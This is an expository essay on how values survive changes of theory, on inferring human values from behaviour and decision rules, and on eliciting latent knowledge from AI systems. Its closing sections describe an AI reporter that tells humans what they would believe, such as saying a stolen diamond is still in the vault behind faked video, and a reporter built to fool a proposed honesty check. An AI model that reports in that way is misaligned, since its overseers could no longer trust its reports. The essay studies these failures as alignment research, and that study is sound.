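Dai thinks people dismiss nihilism too quickly. Human values seem to belong to the everyday model, whose basic parts he calls Self, Other People and Dumb Matter. Many people dislike moral arbitrariness, so a translation into physics would have to be principled enough to satisfy them. But evolution built the everyday model piecemeal, and there may be no principled translation of it. Dai thinks existential angst could be a legitimate response if other approaches to moral philosophy also fail.

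One reader answered that the problem has too many solutions. Many translations work if we only require the coin-collecting robot to keep collecting coins in its old surroundings. This answer does more to support Dai's worry than to ease it, because he was concerned that there is no principled way to choose a translation.

Another reader's better answer is that people already have a translation. The world affects someone's senses, her brain forms an everyday model, and she judges what the model contains. We can treat this process as a function from physical states to values. It works well in ordinary life because it reproduces her present judgments exactly. But it also reproduces her mistakes, such as valuing the welfare of a waxwork she takes for a person, and it doesn't remove Dai's doubt about people who have many copies.

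Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, worries that few human values will fit into much more sophisticated ontologies. He thinks these values began as rough rules for satisfying innate drives, and that it is hard to keep caring about such rules once we understand them. One of his examples is a person who disapproves of betting and then learns that every choice under uncertainty is a kind of bet. This case isn't very troubling, because the person can still tell roulette from buying groceries and disapprove only of roulette.

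Ngo (2022), in *Science-informed normativity*, gives a more convincing example. Two people with almost the same values both oppose coercion. They come to think of a mind as a group of parts, one of which can pressure the others by making them feel guilty. One person decides that she only ever opposed coercing other people, and keeps forcing herself to do her duty. The other decides that coercion within a mind is wrong too, and pressures herself less through guilt. Both have rescued their original value, but the values they now live by are different.

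Someone replied to Ngo that real values always survive. A child who has been looking forward to a cake still values cake when he learns that his mother didn't have time to bake one. In the same way, a believer who learns that there is no God keeps her values but finds that the world is worse than she thought. If she seems to lose a value, what she had valued was really something else, such as a sense of purpose she associated with God.

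The reply is right that a disappointed value is different from a lost one. But the child values cake whether or not there is any, whereas some believers think that other things are good only *because* God wills them. If they stop believing in God, they also lose their reason for valuing those things. The reply also raises the possibility that values might be defined by their robustness to such changes. Values would then survive by definition, but this doesn't help the two opponents of coercion, because each can say that hers was the real value all along.

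### Teleporters and the deep self

People in an ontological crisis rarely give up all their values. In *Beware Selective Nihilism*, Dai (2012) warns against giving them up one at a time. Dai's example is a teleporter that scans a person's body, destroys it, and builds a duplicate elsewhere from new matter. Many people would refuse to use one because they value physical continuity. Yudkowsky had argued that the idea of "the same particles" makes no sense in quantum mechanics, so caring whether the duplicate contains them is a mistake. Dai objects that pain and happiness don't appear in fundamental physics either. If that is a reason to stop caring about physical continuity, it seems to be a reason to stop caring about pain and happiness too.

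In the comments, Tyrrell McAllister replied that a concept doesn't need to be fundamental as long as it reduces to something that is. Pain may well reduce to physics, while on Yudkowsky's account the lasting identity of a particle doesn't reduce to anything. This is a sensible test of whether a rescue is possible, and it avoids the arbitrariness Dai complained about. But Dai answered that Yudkowsky had applied it too quickly. The failure of one account of physical continuity doesn't show that all others fail. An unbroken path through space, for example, might work instead.

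Yudkowsky said that he still valued continuity, but now understood it as continuity of causes or of pattern, which a teleporter preserves. Dai thought people probably value several kinds of continuity. If so, someone who transfers all her concern to the pattern keeps one of her values but loses another without noticing.

Yudkowsky proposes checking a rescue by asking what you would have thought if you had always known the truth and nobody had told you to be upset about it. For the teleporter, the answer may depend on the upbringing we imagine. One of Dai's readers thought *Star Trek* had cured him of any distaste for teleporting when he was very young. Carl Shulman pointed out that teleporting on screen looks like instant travel. He thought viewers would react very differently if the machine slowly burned the original to ashes and grew a copy in a vat.

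Dai recommends keeping all our apparent values until we understand ontological crises better, because we might not be able to recover a value after living without it for a long time. This is sound advice for anyone who can wait. But someone who has to decide today whether to use the teleporter can follow the advice only by not using it, which may be a serious loss if physical continuity turns out not to matter.

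The philosopher Derek Parfit raised a similar problem about personal identity. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity and Ethics*, it seems that I am justified in having special concern for a future person only if he will be me. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit argued that being the same person is no deep further fact, and just consists in physical and psychological continuities. He considered two conclusions. On the *extreme claim*, people have no reason for special concern about their own futures. On the *moderate claim*, relation R gives them such a reason. Velleman's *Persons in Prospect* describes relation R as a combination of psychological connectedness and continuity. Parfit thought both claims were defensible. People who accept either claim can be consistent, like Yudkowsky's indifferent agent and the one who values physical heat.

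The moderate claim preserves self-concern but changes it in some ways. Connectedness comes in degrees, so a woman of twenty who is only weakly connected to herself at seventy might reasonably care less about her pension. Relation R can also hold between one person and two successors. If surgeons moved each half of her brain into a different body and both patients woke up with her memories and character, she couldn't be identical to both of them, but she would have relation R to each.

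Velleman also points out that "what matters in survival" can refer to two questions: why someone should want to survive, and why she should feel first-personal concern for whoever survives as her. A person could think it doesn't matter whether she has a successor, and still dread the pain of any successor she had.

People who accept Parfit's argument don't all react the same way. In the discussion under *Lesswrong Philosophy and Personal Identity*, one reader had come to care less about personal identity, and now thought that having children and passing on ideas were cheaper and more effective ways to leave something of oneself to the future than having one's body frozen. Another found the arguments just as convincing but said they hadn't changed his values at all.

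The philosopher Mark Johnston thinks the second reaction is the reasonable one. People care about themselves, their families and their friends without first forming a theory of what a self is. If they later come to believe in a soul or some other deep self, they add that belief to a concern they already had, so refuting it doesn't undermine the concern. Johnston also argued that Parfit's reasoning would imply that nothing matters. If identity doesn't matter because it just consists in other facts, then those facts don't matter either, because they consist in movements of particles that don't matter in themselves. This is close to Dai's argument about pain and happiness.

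Parfit answered in 1995 that identity is a special case. Someone who knew all the facts about the continuities and understood the concept of a person could work out who is who, and any remaining question would be about how to use words. But someone who understood our concepts and knew how every particle in a person's body moved could not work out from this everything that matters about that person. This answer avoids nihilism, but it relies on a distinction between kinds of reduction that Johnston's supporters need not accept. The disagreement continues, and Kowalczyk's *Persons, Populations, and Value* (2020) develops new arguments in Parfit's style that identity is unimportant in morality.

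Johnston is probably right about everyday life. When someone wakes up, exactly one person has the body, memories and character she had the night before, so every plausible account of identity picks out the same person. The teleporter separates these features, much as the copying machine did for Clara, so someone who uses it can rescue her self-concern in more than one way. But if she really cared about an indivisible soul, and there are no souls, nothing in the new theory is the thing she valued. She may find that she cares about her successor anyway, but that would be a new concern.

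### Chances and branches

Quantum mechanics assigns probabilities to the results of a measurement. In the many-worlds interpretation, which Hugh Everett proposed in 1957, all the results occur, each in its own branch of the universe. Each branch has a *weight* equal to the probability that standard quantum mechanics gives to its result.

The traveller in the opening example was indifferent between Bangkok (utility 0.75) and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff (utility 1) and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam (utility 0). Suppose a quantum device draws the lottery and she comes to believe in the many-worlds interpretation. She now expects to have one successor in Cardiff and another in Amsterdam, in branches with weights of 3/4 and 1/4. Her old preferences were about chances, but this theory is deterministic.

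The physicist David Deutsch argued in 1999 that a rational agent would treat the weights exactly as she used to treat probabilities, and the philosopher David Wallace later made the argument more rigorous. It begins with equal weights. Suppose the device shows red in one branch and green in another of the same weight. One ticket sends the traveller to Cardiff on red and Amsterdam on green, and a second ticket does the reverse. If someone erases the record of the colour afterwards, both tickets lead to the same physical situation, with one successor in each city and equal weights. If she cares only about the physical situation, she must value the tickets equally, so red and green must count equally. (This wouldn't work in a single world, where the two tickets would take her to different cities.)

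For unequal weights, a further quantum event that she doesn't care about can divide the Cardiff branch into three branches, each with a weight of 1/4. There are then four equal branches, three of them in Cardiff, so the lottery is worth

¾ × 1 + ¼ × 0 = 0.75

and she is still indifferent between it and Bangkok.

This argument assumes that she doesn't care about branching for its own sake. If she weighted every branch equally, the original two branches would be worth ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = 0.5, and she would prefer Bangkok. Wallace replies that there is no definite number of branches, since even the smallest disturbance creates more.

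The philosopher Hilary Greaves argued in 2004 that the traveller doesn't need to be uncertain about anything. The traveller knows that she will have a successor in each city, and the weights measure how much she should care about each one. On this view, the same numbers that used to express her beliefs now express her values.

Huw Price objects that branching gives people new things to care about. If all the traveller's successors are real, she may care how good and bad fortune are distributed among them, as a mother may care about fairness between her children. As with Dai's copies in two rooms, she then can't justify evaluating each outcome separately by assuming that only one is actual.

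| What the traveller cares about | Value of the lottery | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Her successors, in proportion to weight | 0.75 | Indifferent |
| Each branch equally | 0.5 | Bangkok |
| Her worst-off successor | 0 | Bangkok |

Wallace answers that an agent with such concerns will come into conflict with her own successors. Her successor in Cardiff, for example, may see no reason to keep making sacrifices for the one in Amsterdam. Since branching happens all the time, the agent would find it almost impossible to carry out a plan. This is a strong practical reason to follow the weights, but it doesn't show that concern for her worst-off successor is a mistake, any more than the practical advantages of updateless decision theory show that an agent already cared about unrealised possibilities.

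Defenders of many worlds can also point out, as David Papineau has, that nobody has a good explanation of why ordinary chances should guide our choices. If weights do everything else that chances were supposed to do, it would be unfair to demand such an explanation for weights. In Lewis's terms, weights are a very near fit for chance, and someone who adopts them can keep making the same choices. The traveller may still decline, because she formed her preferences about lotteries on the assumption that only one prize would be real. Her old choices can't show whether that assumption mattered to her.

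Some wishes don't fit into the theory at all. A father may want his daughter never to have a serious accident. If many worlds is correct, she has one in some branch whatever he does, and driving carefully only reduces the weight of the branches where it happens. He might decide that a very low weight is all he ever wanted. If he did want it never to happen, he can't get what he wanted.

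## Learning values from someone whose decision rule is unknown or different

An agent who carries her own values into a new theory can at least ask herself how she feels about a difficult case. A machine that works for her has to infer her values from evidence such as her choices, so it must assume something about how her values lead to those choices. If she follows a different decision rule from the one it assumes, it may learn the wrong values and then pursue them effectively.

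### Inferring a reward from behaviour

In reinforcement learning, a designer writes a *reward function*, which assigns a number to each step an agent takes, and the agent looks for a policy that earns the highest total. *Inverse reinforcement learning* works backwards, observing someone's policy and inferring the reward function behind it. This requires a *behavioural model*, an assumed rule that links reward to behaviour. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, list the three most common models:

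- *Optimality*: she always takes an action with the highest expected total reward.
- *Boltzmann rationality*: she takes action a with a probability proportional to e^(β·Q(a)), where Q(a) is the best total reward she can expect after a, and β measures how reliably she picks better actions.
- *Maximal causal entropy*: she maximises her total reward plus a bonus for keeping her actions varied.

Suppose a man drinks coffee on 73% of mornings and tea on the rest. The Boltzmann model with β = 1 implies that his utility for coffee is 1 higher than for tea, because e/(e + 1) is about 0.73. The optimality model implies that he values them equally, since otherwise he would always choose the one he valued more.

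*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) points out that an engineer who only wants a robot to imitate an expert needn't care whether the inferred reward is what the expert really wanted. That question matters a great deal for ambitious value learning, which *What is ambitious value learning?* describes as learning a utility function so that an AI can do better for people than they could do for themselves. Such an AI can't just copy people, so it needs to know which parts of their behaviour express their values and which parts are mistakes.

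### A person who takes one box

Suppose Greta faces Newcomb's problem with a predictor who is right 99% of the time, and takes only the opaque box. A program that assumes she follows causal decision theory gives her some probability q, between 0 and 1, that the million is there. It can then explain her choice only if

q·[u($1,001,000) − u($1,000,000)] + (1 − q)·[u($1,000) − u($0)] ≤ 0

The brackets contain the value to Greta of an extra $1,000 with and without the million. At least one of these values must be zero or negative, so the program must infer that Greta doesn't want another $1,000 in that case. If it manages her finances, it may not claim a $1,000 tax refund for her.

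The program could instead conclude that she values the act itself, and that leaving $1,000 behind satisfies her at least as much as having it. She also loses the refund if the program describes the act as "leaving money behind", but not if it describes the act as "leaving a transparent box behind when a predictor has studied her". However, a value as narrow as the second one does little more than record what she did.

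A program that assumes evidential decision theory has no such difficulty. If we set u($0) to 0 and ignore the small difference in utility between $1,000,000 and $1,001,000, her choice implies only that a million dollars is worth at least 1.01 times as much to her as a thousand, as we would expect of someone who likes money.

The evidential assumption does just as much harm when it is wrong. If a causal decision theorist takes both boxes, an evidential program concludes that $1,000,000 is worth at most 1.01 times as much to him as $1,000. It would then choose a certain $1,000 for him over a 98% chance of $1,000,000. The program could avoid this conclusion by supposing that he doubts the predictor, since taking both boxes maximises expected money under evidential theory if the predictor is right less than 50.05% of the time, but it would then be wrong about his beliefs instead of his values.

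Taking one box doesn't prove that Greta follows evidential theory either. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) defends a rule close to updateless decision theory, on which an agent treats her decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and chooses the output that would lead to the best result. An agent following this rule also takes one box, but she differs from an evidential agent in the *smoking lesion*, an imaginary case where smoking is harmless but a lesion causes both cancer and a tendency to smoke. Suppose 80% of smokers and 20% of others get cancer. An evidential agent abstains because smoking is evidence that she will get cancer, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares's agent smokes if she enjoys it. If Greta smokes, an evidential program has to infer that cancer is less than 1.7 times as bad for her as smoking is pleasant.

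It would be sensible for the program to watch Greta make ordinary choices first. Causal and evidential decision theory agree about these, so it could learn her utilities from them and use Newcomb's problem only to find out which theory she follows. This helps less if she might follow Buchak's rule, which can affect her choices even when she is betting on a coin flip. The approach also assumes that Greta's ordinary choices are a reasonable attempt to get what she wants, which her behaviour alone can't establish.

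### Many explanations of one policy

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, model a person as a reward function and a *planner*, which turns the reward function into a policy. The planner includes the person's decision theory and all their biases. An observer sees only the policy, and many pairs of planner and reward function produce the same one. Each row below shows a pair that fits Greta's choice of one box.

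| How she chooses | What she values | What an AI would do for her |
|---|---|---|
| Best act by evidential theory | Having money | Claim her refund |
| Best act by causal theory | Leaving money behind | Leave the refund unclaimed |
| Worst act by evidential theory | Losing money | Give her savings away |
| One box, whatever she values | Nothing | Anything at all |

Any reward function fits any policy, because we can pair it with a planner that ignores the reward and outputs that policy. More observation doesn't help, since Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the AI already knows the person's complete policy and how her environment works, and so can predict everything she will do. They also apply an earlier theorem about corrupted rewards to show that if every reward function remains possible, then whatever the AI does, its loss under at least one of them will be half the largest possible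 loss or more.

Scientists often choose the simplest of several theories that fit the data equally well. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a planner-reward pair by the length of the shortest program that generates it, and argue that the simplest pairs are absurd. Running a pair's planner on its reward function produces the policy, so a program for any pair that fits the policy can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy itself. But once we have the policy, a few more lines of code produce a pair that fits it. For example, we can define a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for everything else, with a planner that always takes the action with the highest immediate reward. This pair implies that the person never makes mistakes.

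The correct pair is probably much longer, because it has to describe her biases in detail. For example, thinking of an irrelevant number shifts people's estimates of what goods are worth, and this effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A correct planner would have to get such differences right. Armstrong and Mindermann offer this part of the argument as a conjecture, supported by evidence that people disagree about what counts as rational and even change their own minds when someone asks the question differently.

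The reversed pair doesn't depend on that conjecture. If Greta maximises money, we can put a minus sign in front of the reward and another in front of the planner, so she values losing money and always does the worst thing by that standard. The two signs cancel, so her predicted behaviour is the same, and the program is only slightly longer. A preference for simplicity therefore gives the AI almost no reason to think she wants to gain money rather than lose it.

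The length of a program depends on the programming language, so one could invent a language in which the correct pair has the shortest program. But we would already have to know which pair was correct to design that language. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument requires only a language in which operations like changing a sign or finding the largest number in a list are easy, as they are in ordinary programming languages.

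A better objection is that people routinely work out each other's values and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this, and conclude that people must share what they call *normative assumptions* about which goals are likely and what counts as a reasonable attempt to achieve them. An AI would need such assumptions too. One commenter on *What is ambitious value learning?* suggested examining the brain as well as behaviour, but added that we would still need to know how to interpret what we found.

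Another possible assumption is that people may be mistaken about anything except how they want their lives to go. A commenter on that post replied that he was almost certainly mistaken about his own wishes here too. For example, he wanted freedom from manipulation only because he didn't know how to safely let an AI change his mind about his values. The assumption may still be good enough for a fairly good future, but it comes from the AI's designers, not from anything the AI has observed.

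### Errors that matter and errors that don't

No behavioural model will describe a person perfectly, so it is important to know which errors an AI can tolerate. Skalse and Abate (2022) call a model robust to an error if the program still learns a good enough reward function. They use two standards for "good enough": the weaker requires the learned reward to recommend the same best policies as the true one, and the stronger requires it to rank all policies in the same order.

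By the weaker standard, the Boltzmann model identifies the right policies if the person takes every action at least occasionally and the best ones most often, whatever the exact probabilities are. By the stronger standard, the only error it tolerates is a wrong value of β. If the coffee drinker's real β is 2, coffee is worth only 0.5 more to him than tea. A program that assumes β = 1 doubles this difference and all the others, so every ranking stays the same. The optimality model tolerates no errors by either standard.

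The theorems cover ordinary sequences of decisions, in which the next state depends only on the present state and the action. Newcomb's problem doesn't fit, because the box's contents depend on Greta's policy. But her case violates the condition that protects the Boltzmann model. If a program assumes causal decision theory and she reliably takes one box, the act she takes most often is not the best one under that theory.

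A mistake about how much people care about the future is more dangerous. Suppose Greta gives each step 95% of the weight of the step before it, but a program uses 90%. The program could add a reward of 900 for entering the library and a penalty of 1,000 for leaving it one step later. At the program's rate, these add up to 900 − 0.9 × 1,000 = 0, so they don't change how well a reward function fits her behaviour. At Greta's rate, they add up to 900 − 0.95 × 1,000 = −50. (For longer visits, a penalty of 100 for each extra step keeps the total at zero at the program's rate.) If we multiply all these numbers by a thousand, the reward function implies that avoiding the library is the most important thing in her life, and the program's data still can't rule this out.

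*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that assuming a nearly correct discount rate does not guarantee a nearly correct learned ranking, contrary to what Skalse and Abate had guessed in 2022. The paper measures the distance between reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that both rank all policies identically. If the assumed discount rate is even slightly wrong, the distance between the learned and true reward functions has no guaranteed bound below 0.5, and two reward functions that far apart are almost unrelated. The same is true of any mistake about what the person's actions lead to.

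These are worst cases. A program would infer that Greta dreads libraries only if it selected a very strange reward function, and most programs would select a simpler one. Skalse and Abate suggest that we might avoid the problem by considering only a limited set of reward functions, but then we have to be sure that the true one is in the set. In the extreme case where only a single kind of step has any reward, an error in the discount rate does no harm because the rate no longer affects which policies are best, but few people have values that simple.

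Even a correct behavioural model may not yield a reward that works in other environments. In their 2022 paper, Skalse and Abate proved that none of the standard models can guarantee that a reward learned in one environment leads to the right policies in another, where the same actions have different results. A program that has watched Greta only in her own town may find several reward functions that imply the same choices there but different choices abroad. *Partial Identifiability* cites a result by Haoyang Cao and colleagues that combining observations from several environments reduces the ambiguity.

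### Learning the biases along with the reward

If every assumed behavioural model is wrong, perhaps a program could learn the model from data along with the person's values. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, introduce the problem with the example of a graduate student who starts writing a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. The student underestimated how long the work would take. A program that instead assumed that the student overvalued short-term rewards might infer that the student enjoys writing all night, and delete the paper so that the student can write it again.

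Because behaviour alone isn't enough to separate the planner from the reward, Shah and colleagues assumed that a person plans the same way in similar tasks. They also tried two ways of narrowing down the planner. In one, they gave the program the rewards for some tasks, so that it could learn from these how the person plans. In the other, they assumed that the person was close to optimal, which excludes the reversed pair. They tested both on simulated people moving around a grid, who were overconfident, underconfident, short-sighted or easily tempted by nearby rewards.

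Learning the planner sometimes gave better results than assuming the wrong one. But Shah and colleagues had to represent the planner with a neural network, and the network's inaccuracies outweighed the benefit of learning the biases. An exact planner with a slightly wrong model of the person worked better. They concluded that, for the foreseeable future, programs would need some built-in knowledge of human biases. The obstacle was partly technical, so better networks could make learning the planner the better option, but the added assumptions would still be needed.

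*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) examined how much it matters to model a person's bias correctly. It used simulated people because nobody knows a real person's true reward function. In 20 small random environments, each with 10 states and 2 actions, a simulated person had one of 64 possible reward functions, and a program watched up to 30 steps and calculated the probability of each function. When the program wrongly treated a biased person as rational apart from random errors, it could do worse than if it had ignored her behaviour and kept its initial guess. When it assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong strength, it still did better than a program that assumed random errors.

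When the program knew exactly how the person was biased, it often learned more from her than from a perfectly rational person. When the program saw 30 steps, this held for seven of the eight kinds of bias, at one or more strengths. Chan and colleagues give driving as an example. A rational driver may merge behind a slow car whether or not she likes speed, because overtaking would not benefit her in the end. A short-sighted driver starts to overtake if she likes speed and stays in lane if she doesn't, so the program can infer her preference from what she does.

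Newcomb's problem is similar, although neither decision theory need be a bias. A causal decision theorist who always prefers more money takes both boxes, so his choice doesn't show how much more he values a million dollars than a thousand. An evidential decision theorist's choice does depend on the strength of that preference, but a program can learn it from her choice only if her decision theory is known.

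De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, proposed learning a person's values together with the reasons for them. Suppose Miriam gets a flu vaccination because she wants to avoid flu. An inverse reinforcement learner might infer that being vaccinated is rewarding in itself. If flu is worth −10 to her and the vaccine cuts her risk from 20% to 5%, being vaccinated is worth 0.15 × 10 = 1.5. A program that stored the 1.5 as a basic reward would keep vaccinating her after flu had died out, while one that stored the reason would stop and could also predict that she would value other ways of avoiding flu.

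De Font-Reaulx calculates the value of an outcome as its value in itself plus the difference it makes to other outcomes. The simple version measures this difference with ordinary conditional probabilities, as evidential theory does. The recommended version uses the probabilities that would hold if something outside the model had brought the outcome about, so it ignores anything the outcome is merely a sign of, as causal theory does. In Greta's case, the recommended version implies that taking only one box costs her $1,000 and gains her nothing. The proposal is a good way to learn about flu vaccinations, but anyone using it to interpret Greta would still have to decide which kind of probability describes her reasoning.

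### Whose beliefs and whose decision theory

De Font-Reaulx also asks what an AI should do for someone who smokes only because she wrongly believes that it is harmless. If it acts on her values and its own beliefs, it will discourage her. If it acts on her values and her beliefs, it will buy her cigarettes. Demski has defended a version of the second approach under the name *policy alignment*. For an AI considering act a, the two approaches maximise different sums over the possible states of the world, s:

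Her values, the AI's beliefs: Σ P_AI(s | a)·U_person(s)

Her values, her beliefs: Σ P_person(s | a)·U_person(s)

Suppose a plan is worth 10 to a person if it works and −20 if it fails, and doing nothing is worth 0. An AI that gives the plan a 90% chance of working calculates 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7 and goes ahead. She gives it a 50% chance, so by her beliefs it is worth −5 and she would want the AI to do nothing. If there is no time to settle the disagreement, a policy-aligned AI does nothing, as she would want.

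Demski's most interesting argument is that an AI may be unable to separate Nora's values from her beliefs. Under Jeffrey's theory, two descriptions fitted her preferences equally well. On the first, her car was worth 14 with fuel and 2 without. On the second, it was worth 18 with fuel and 2 without, but fuel was less likely. Suppose an AI thinks the chance of fuel is 90%, and somebody offers to exchange the car for one with half a tank. If Nora values that car at 13 on the first description, this converts to about 15.5 on the second. Using its own estimate of 90%, the AI would value her current car at 12.8 on the first description and accept the exchange, but at 16.4 on the second and refuse it.

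| Description of Nora | Her car, by the AI's beliefs | Car with half a tank | What the AI does |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12.8 | 13 | Exchanges it |
| Second | 16.4 | 15.5 | Keeps it |

The AI's decision depends on which description it happened to learn, even though no one could tell from Nora's preferences which one is right. A policy-aligned AI combines her values with the beliefs that go with them, so it makes the same decision with either description.

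The AI can also adopt the person's decision theory. The formula above uses conditional probabilities, which suit someone who follows evidential decision theory. Demski would replace them with causal probabilities for someone who thinks causally. The AI then learns her beliefs, values and decision rule together, so it doesn't have to use her utilities with a decision rule of its own.

One of Demski's examples shows how this might matter. A predictor puts $1,000 in a box if it expects the AI to take only half the money, and $10 if it expects the AI to take everything. The AI can't recognise its own decision in the prediction, but its initial knowledge includes a proof of what the predictor does, so the amount looks fixed to it. An AI that uses its own beliefs therefore takes everything and gets $10. The person it works for doesn't know of the proof, and might well endorse a policy of taking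 half, which yields $500.

A critic in the discussion thought that such an AI was bad at maximising her utility, and that she needs an AI with a better decision theory and has no reason to want it to use her beliefs. The critic also argued that an AI that knows the winning lottery numbers should buy the ticket, even if its owner thinks lotteries are a waste of money. Demski answered that the owner would approve of a policy of buying tickets whenever the AI knows the numbers, provided she trusts its judgment about lotteries, but that if she has good reason not to trust it, she is right to want it to leave lotteries alone.

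This is a good answer for people who know when to trust an AI, but if the smoker also distrusts the AI's views on health, a policy-aligned AI will go on buying her cigarettes. Dai also had doubts, because he was too confused about what his own probabilities should be to want an AI to adopt them uncritically. If probabilities are objective, he would like the AI to find the correct ones. If they express how much he cares about each possible world, perhaps it should use his. Demski conceded that it is unclear how a person's beliefs should change with further thought, and he was not fully committed to the proposal. The AI would also need its own beliefs to estimate what the smoker believes and wants, so it could still be wrong about her.

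### Scoring the act or scoring the result

An AI could also let a human overseer score its acts and try to earn the highest score. Caspar Oesterheld has analysed which decision theory such an *approval-directed* agent ends up following. The overseer uses a decision theory to score acts, and the AI uses one to predict its score.

Suppose the AI faces Newcomb's problem on Greta's behalf. If she scores only the AI's choice, using evidential decision theory, taking one box earns the higher score. The choice directly determines the score, so a causal AI and an evidential AI will each take one box. But if she instead gives the AI a point for every dollar she receives, the AI faces Newcomb's problem in points, so a causal AI will take both boxes and an evidential AI will take one.

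| How Greta scores the AI | A causal AI takes | An evidential AI takes |
|---|---|---|
| The act, by evidential theory | One box | One box |
| The act, by causal theory | Both boxes | Both boxes |
| The money she receives | Both boxes | One box |

Scoring an AI by results can fail Greta, although it seems the safest way to make the AI share her goal because it requires no theory about acts. If the AI follows causal decision theory, the predictor will usually expect it to take both boxes, and she will get $1,000. Scoring acts avoids this, but she then has to recognise the situation as Newcomb's problem and judge it correctly herself. The analysis also assumes that the AI is trying to maximise its score, but a system trained with scores may have learned to pursue something else.

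Developers don't usually choose a decision theory for a language model, but a model may favour one anyway. In 2024, Oesterheld and colleagues compiled questions about problems like Newcomb's. They used questions with answers that all decision theorists accept to test whether a model could reason about such problems, and questions on which theorists disagree to test which view it favoured. The tested models, which came from several developers, differed considerably in their views. Those that reasoned better tended to favour evidential decision theory, and a model's view was fairly consistent across different kinds of question.

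This pattern doesn't show that better reasoning leads to evidential theory. The more capable models' training data may have included more of the same online discussions, or their training may have differed in other ways. A written answer about an imaginary predictor is also weak evidence of what a model would do as an agent with real money at stake. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the pattern may not hold for current models.

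## Finding human concepts inside an AI's model

A program that knew exactly how Greta makes decisions would still have to work out what her values refer to. In the examples so far, she and the program described outcomes in the same terms, such as dollars and boxes. A more capable AI may model the world more accurately than she does, using different concepts. If she wants her neighbours to be happy, the AI has to find out which part of its own model, if any, represents a neighbour's happiness.

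### Values that depend on unobserved things

A *latent variable* is a quantity in a model that explains what people observe but that nobody observes directly. Even a tree is latent, because a person's eyes receive only light and her brain infers the tree. In 2020, the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth pointed out in *The Pointers Problem* that most of what people value is latent. Suppose a woman hopes that her brother, who went missing ten years ago, is living happily. She wants this to be true, not just to believe it, so her value depends on something she may never learn. An AI that works for her has to find what corresponds to her brother's happiness in its own model, and Wentworth calls this the *pointers problem*.

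An AI that learns only from people's judgments can easily get this wrong. Wentworth imagines one that shows someone pictures from several possible worlds and asks her to rank the worlds. One world has a genocide that the pictures don't show, so she ranks it as high as worlds without one. She ranks a world low only if its pictures include news reports of mass graves. The AI may conclude that she wants genocides kept out of the news.

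She could rank the AI's possible actions instead, but she can't foresee all their consequences, and some actions may not fit into her model. Genetic engineering, for example, would have made no sense to a premodern thinker. Her own choices are no better as evidence, because they don't show how much she values the happiness of people she can't affect.

The AI also has to choose between its own model of the world and that of the person whose values it is trying to satisfy. Her model may make wrong predictions, but the AI's may not contain the things she values. Wentworth's example is someone who wants ghosts to be happy. Trees are a much easier case, since examining one tree helps to predict what others will be like, so any model that predicts well will probably contain something like the concept of a tree.

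One suggestion is that the AI should use whichever model the person would trust to track what she cares about. This works well for the missing brother, because his sister would presumably trust a good detective's model more than her own. It works less well for the woman who believes in ghosts, because she has no reason to trust a model that leaves them out. What the AI should do for her then seems to depend on what she would want if there were no ghosts, which a general method for matching models can't determine.

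### Two reporters with the same training record

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) studies how to train an AI to report what it knows. The report, published by the AI safety organisation Alignment Research Center, uses the example of an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. A *predictor* takes a camera's video and a proposed series of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The AI then carries out the actions whose predicted video looks best to people.

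Some series of actions are too complicated for people to follow, and one might let a thief take the diamond and tamper with the camera so that it still shows a diamond. The predictor must represent the tampering somehow to predict the video. Christiano and colleagues therefore consider training a *reporter*, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the vault?"

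People can supply correct answers only for cases they understand, so the reporter has to learn from those. At least two reporters would do equally well in training:

- The *direct translator* converts the predictor's state into human terms. If the predictor records what is at every point in space, this reporter finds the diamond's position and reports whether it is inside the vault.
- The *human simulator* uses only the video and the actions, and works out what a person would conclude from them.

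| Case | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody enters the vault | Diamond is there | Diamond is there |
| A thief takes the diamond on camera | Diamond is gone | Diamond is gone |
| A thief takes it and fakes the video | Diamond is gone | Diamond is there |

Only the third case distinguishes the reporters, and people would label it wrongly. If such mistakes get into the training data, the human simulator fits the data better because it reproduces them.

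The Alignment Research Center offered prizes for ideas, and said in *Prizes for ELK proposals* that it did not know how to do direct translation. One idea was to reward reporters whose answers depend more on the predictor's internal state, since the human simulator ignores most of that state. *ELK prize results* describes a reporter that defeats this by using the predictor's state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the stories that a person would find consistent with the video. Its answers vary with the state but reveal nothing about the diamond. When simulating a person is simpler and faster than translating, this reporter is too, so a preference for simple or fast reporters would not exclude it.

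### Research on the problem in 2025 and 2026

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) proved versions of this worry as theorems in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They call an answer honest if it gives the value that the AI considers most probable. They call an AI "robustly capable" if it does as well as possible by the standard of its training, even when conditions change. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the AI can learn to predict, every robustly capable AI will simulate the evaluator. If the evaluator would make mistakes only outside training, a training method that doesn't favor some robustly capable AIs over others may still produce one that simulates the evaluator.

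The second theorem doesn't establish how likely the bad result is. It also doesn't cover methods that choose between AIs by looking inside them, and much recent work looks inside AIs. *Split Personality Training* (2026) cites findings that simple probes of a language model's internal activity can recover correct answers even when the model's output is wrong. Its own method trains a second persona within the model to report information the model has.

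*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) instead trains a model with evaluators of varying reliability, conditions it on each evaluator's reliability, and then asks for answers that an ideal evaluator would approve. This could make a simulator useful, since a simulated ideal evaluator would report the stolen diamond. But the training included no ideal evaluator, so the result depends on how the model extrapolates from the evaluators it was trained with.

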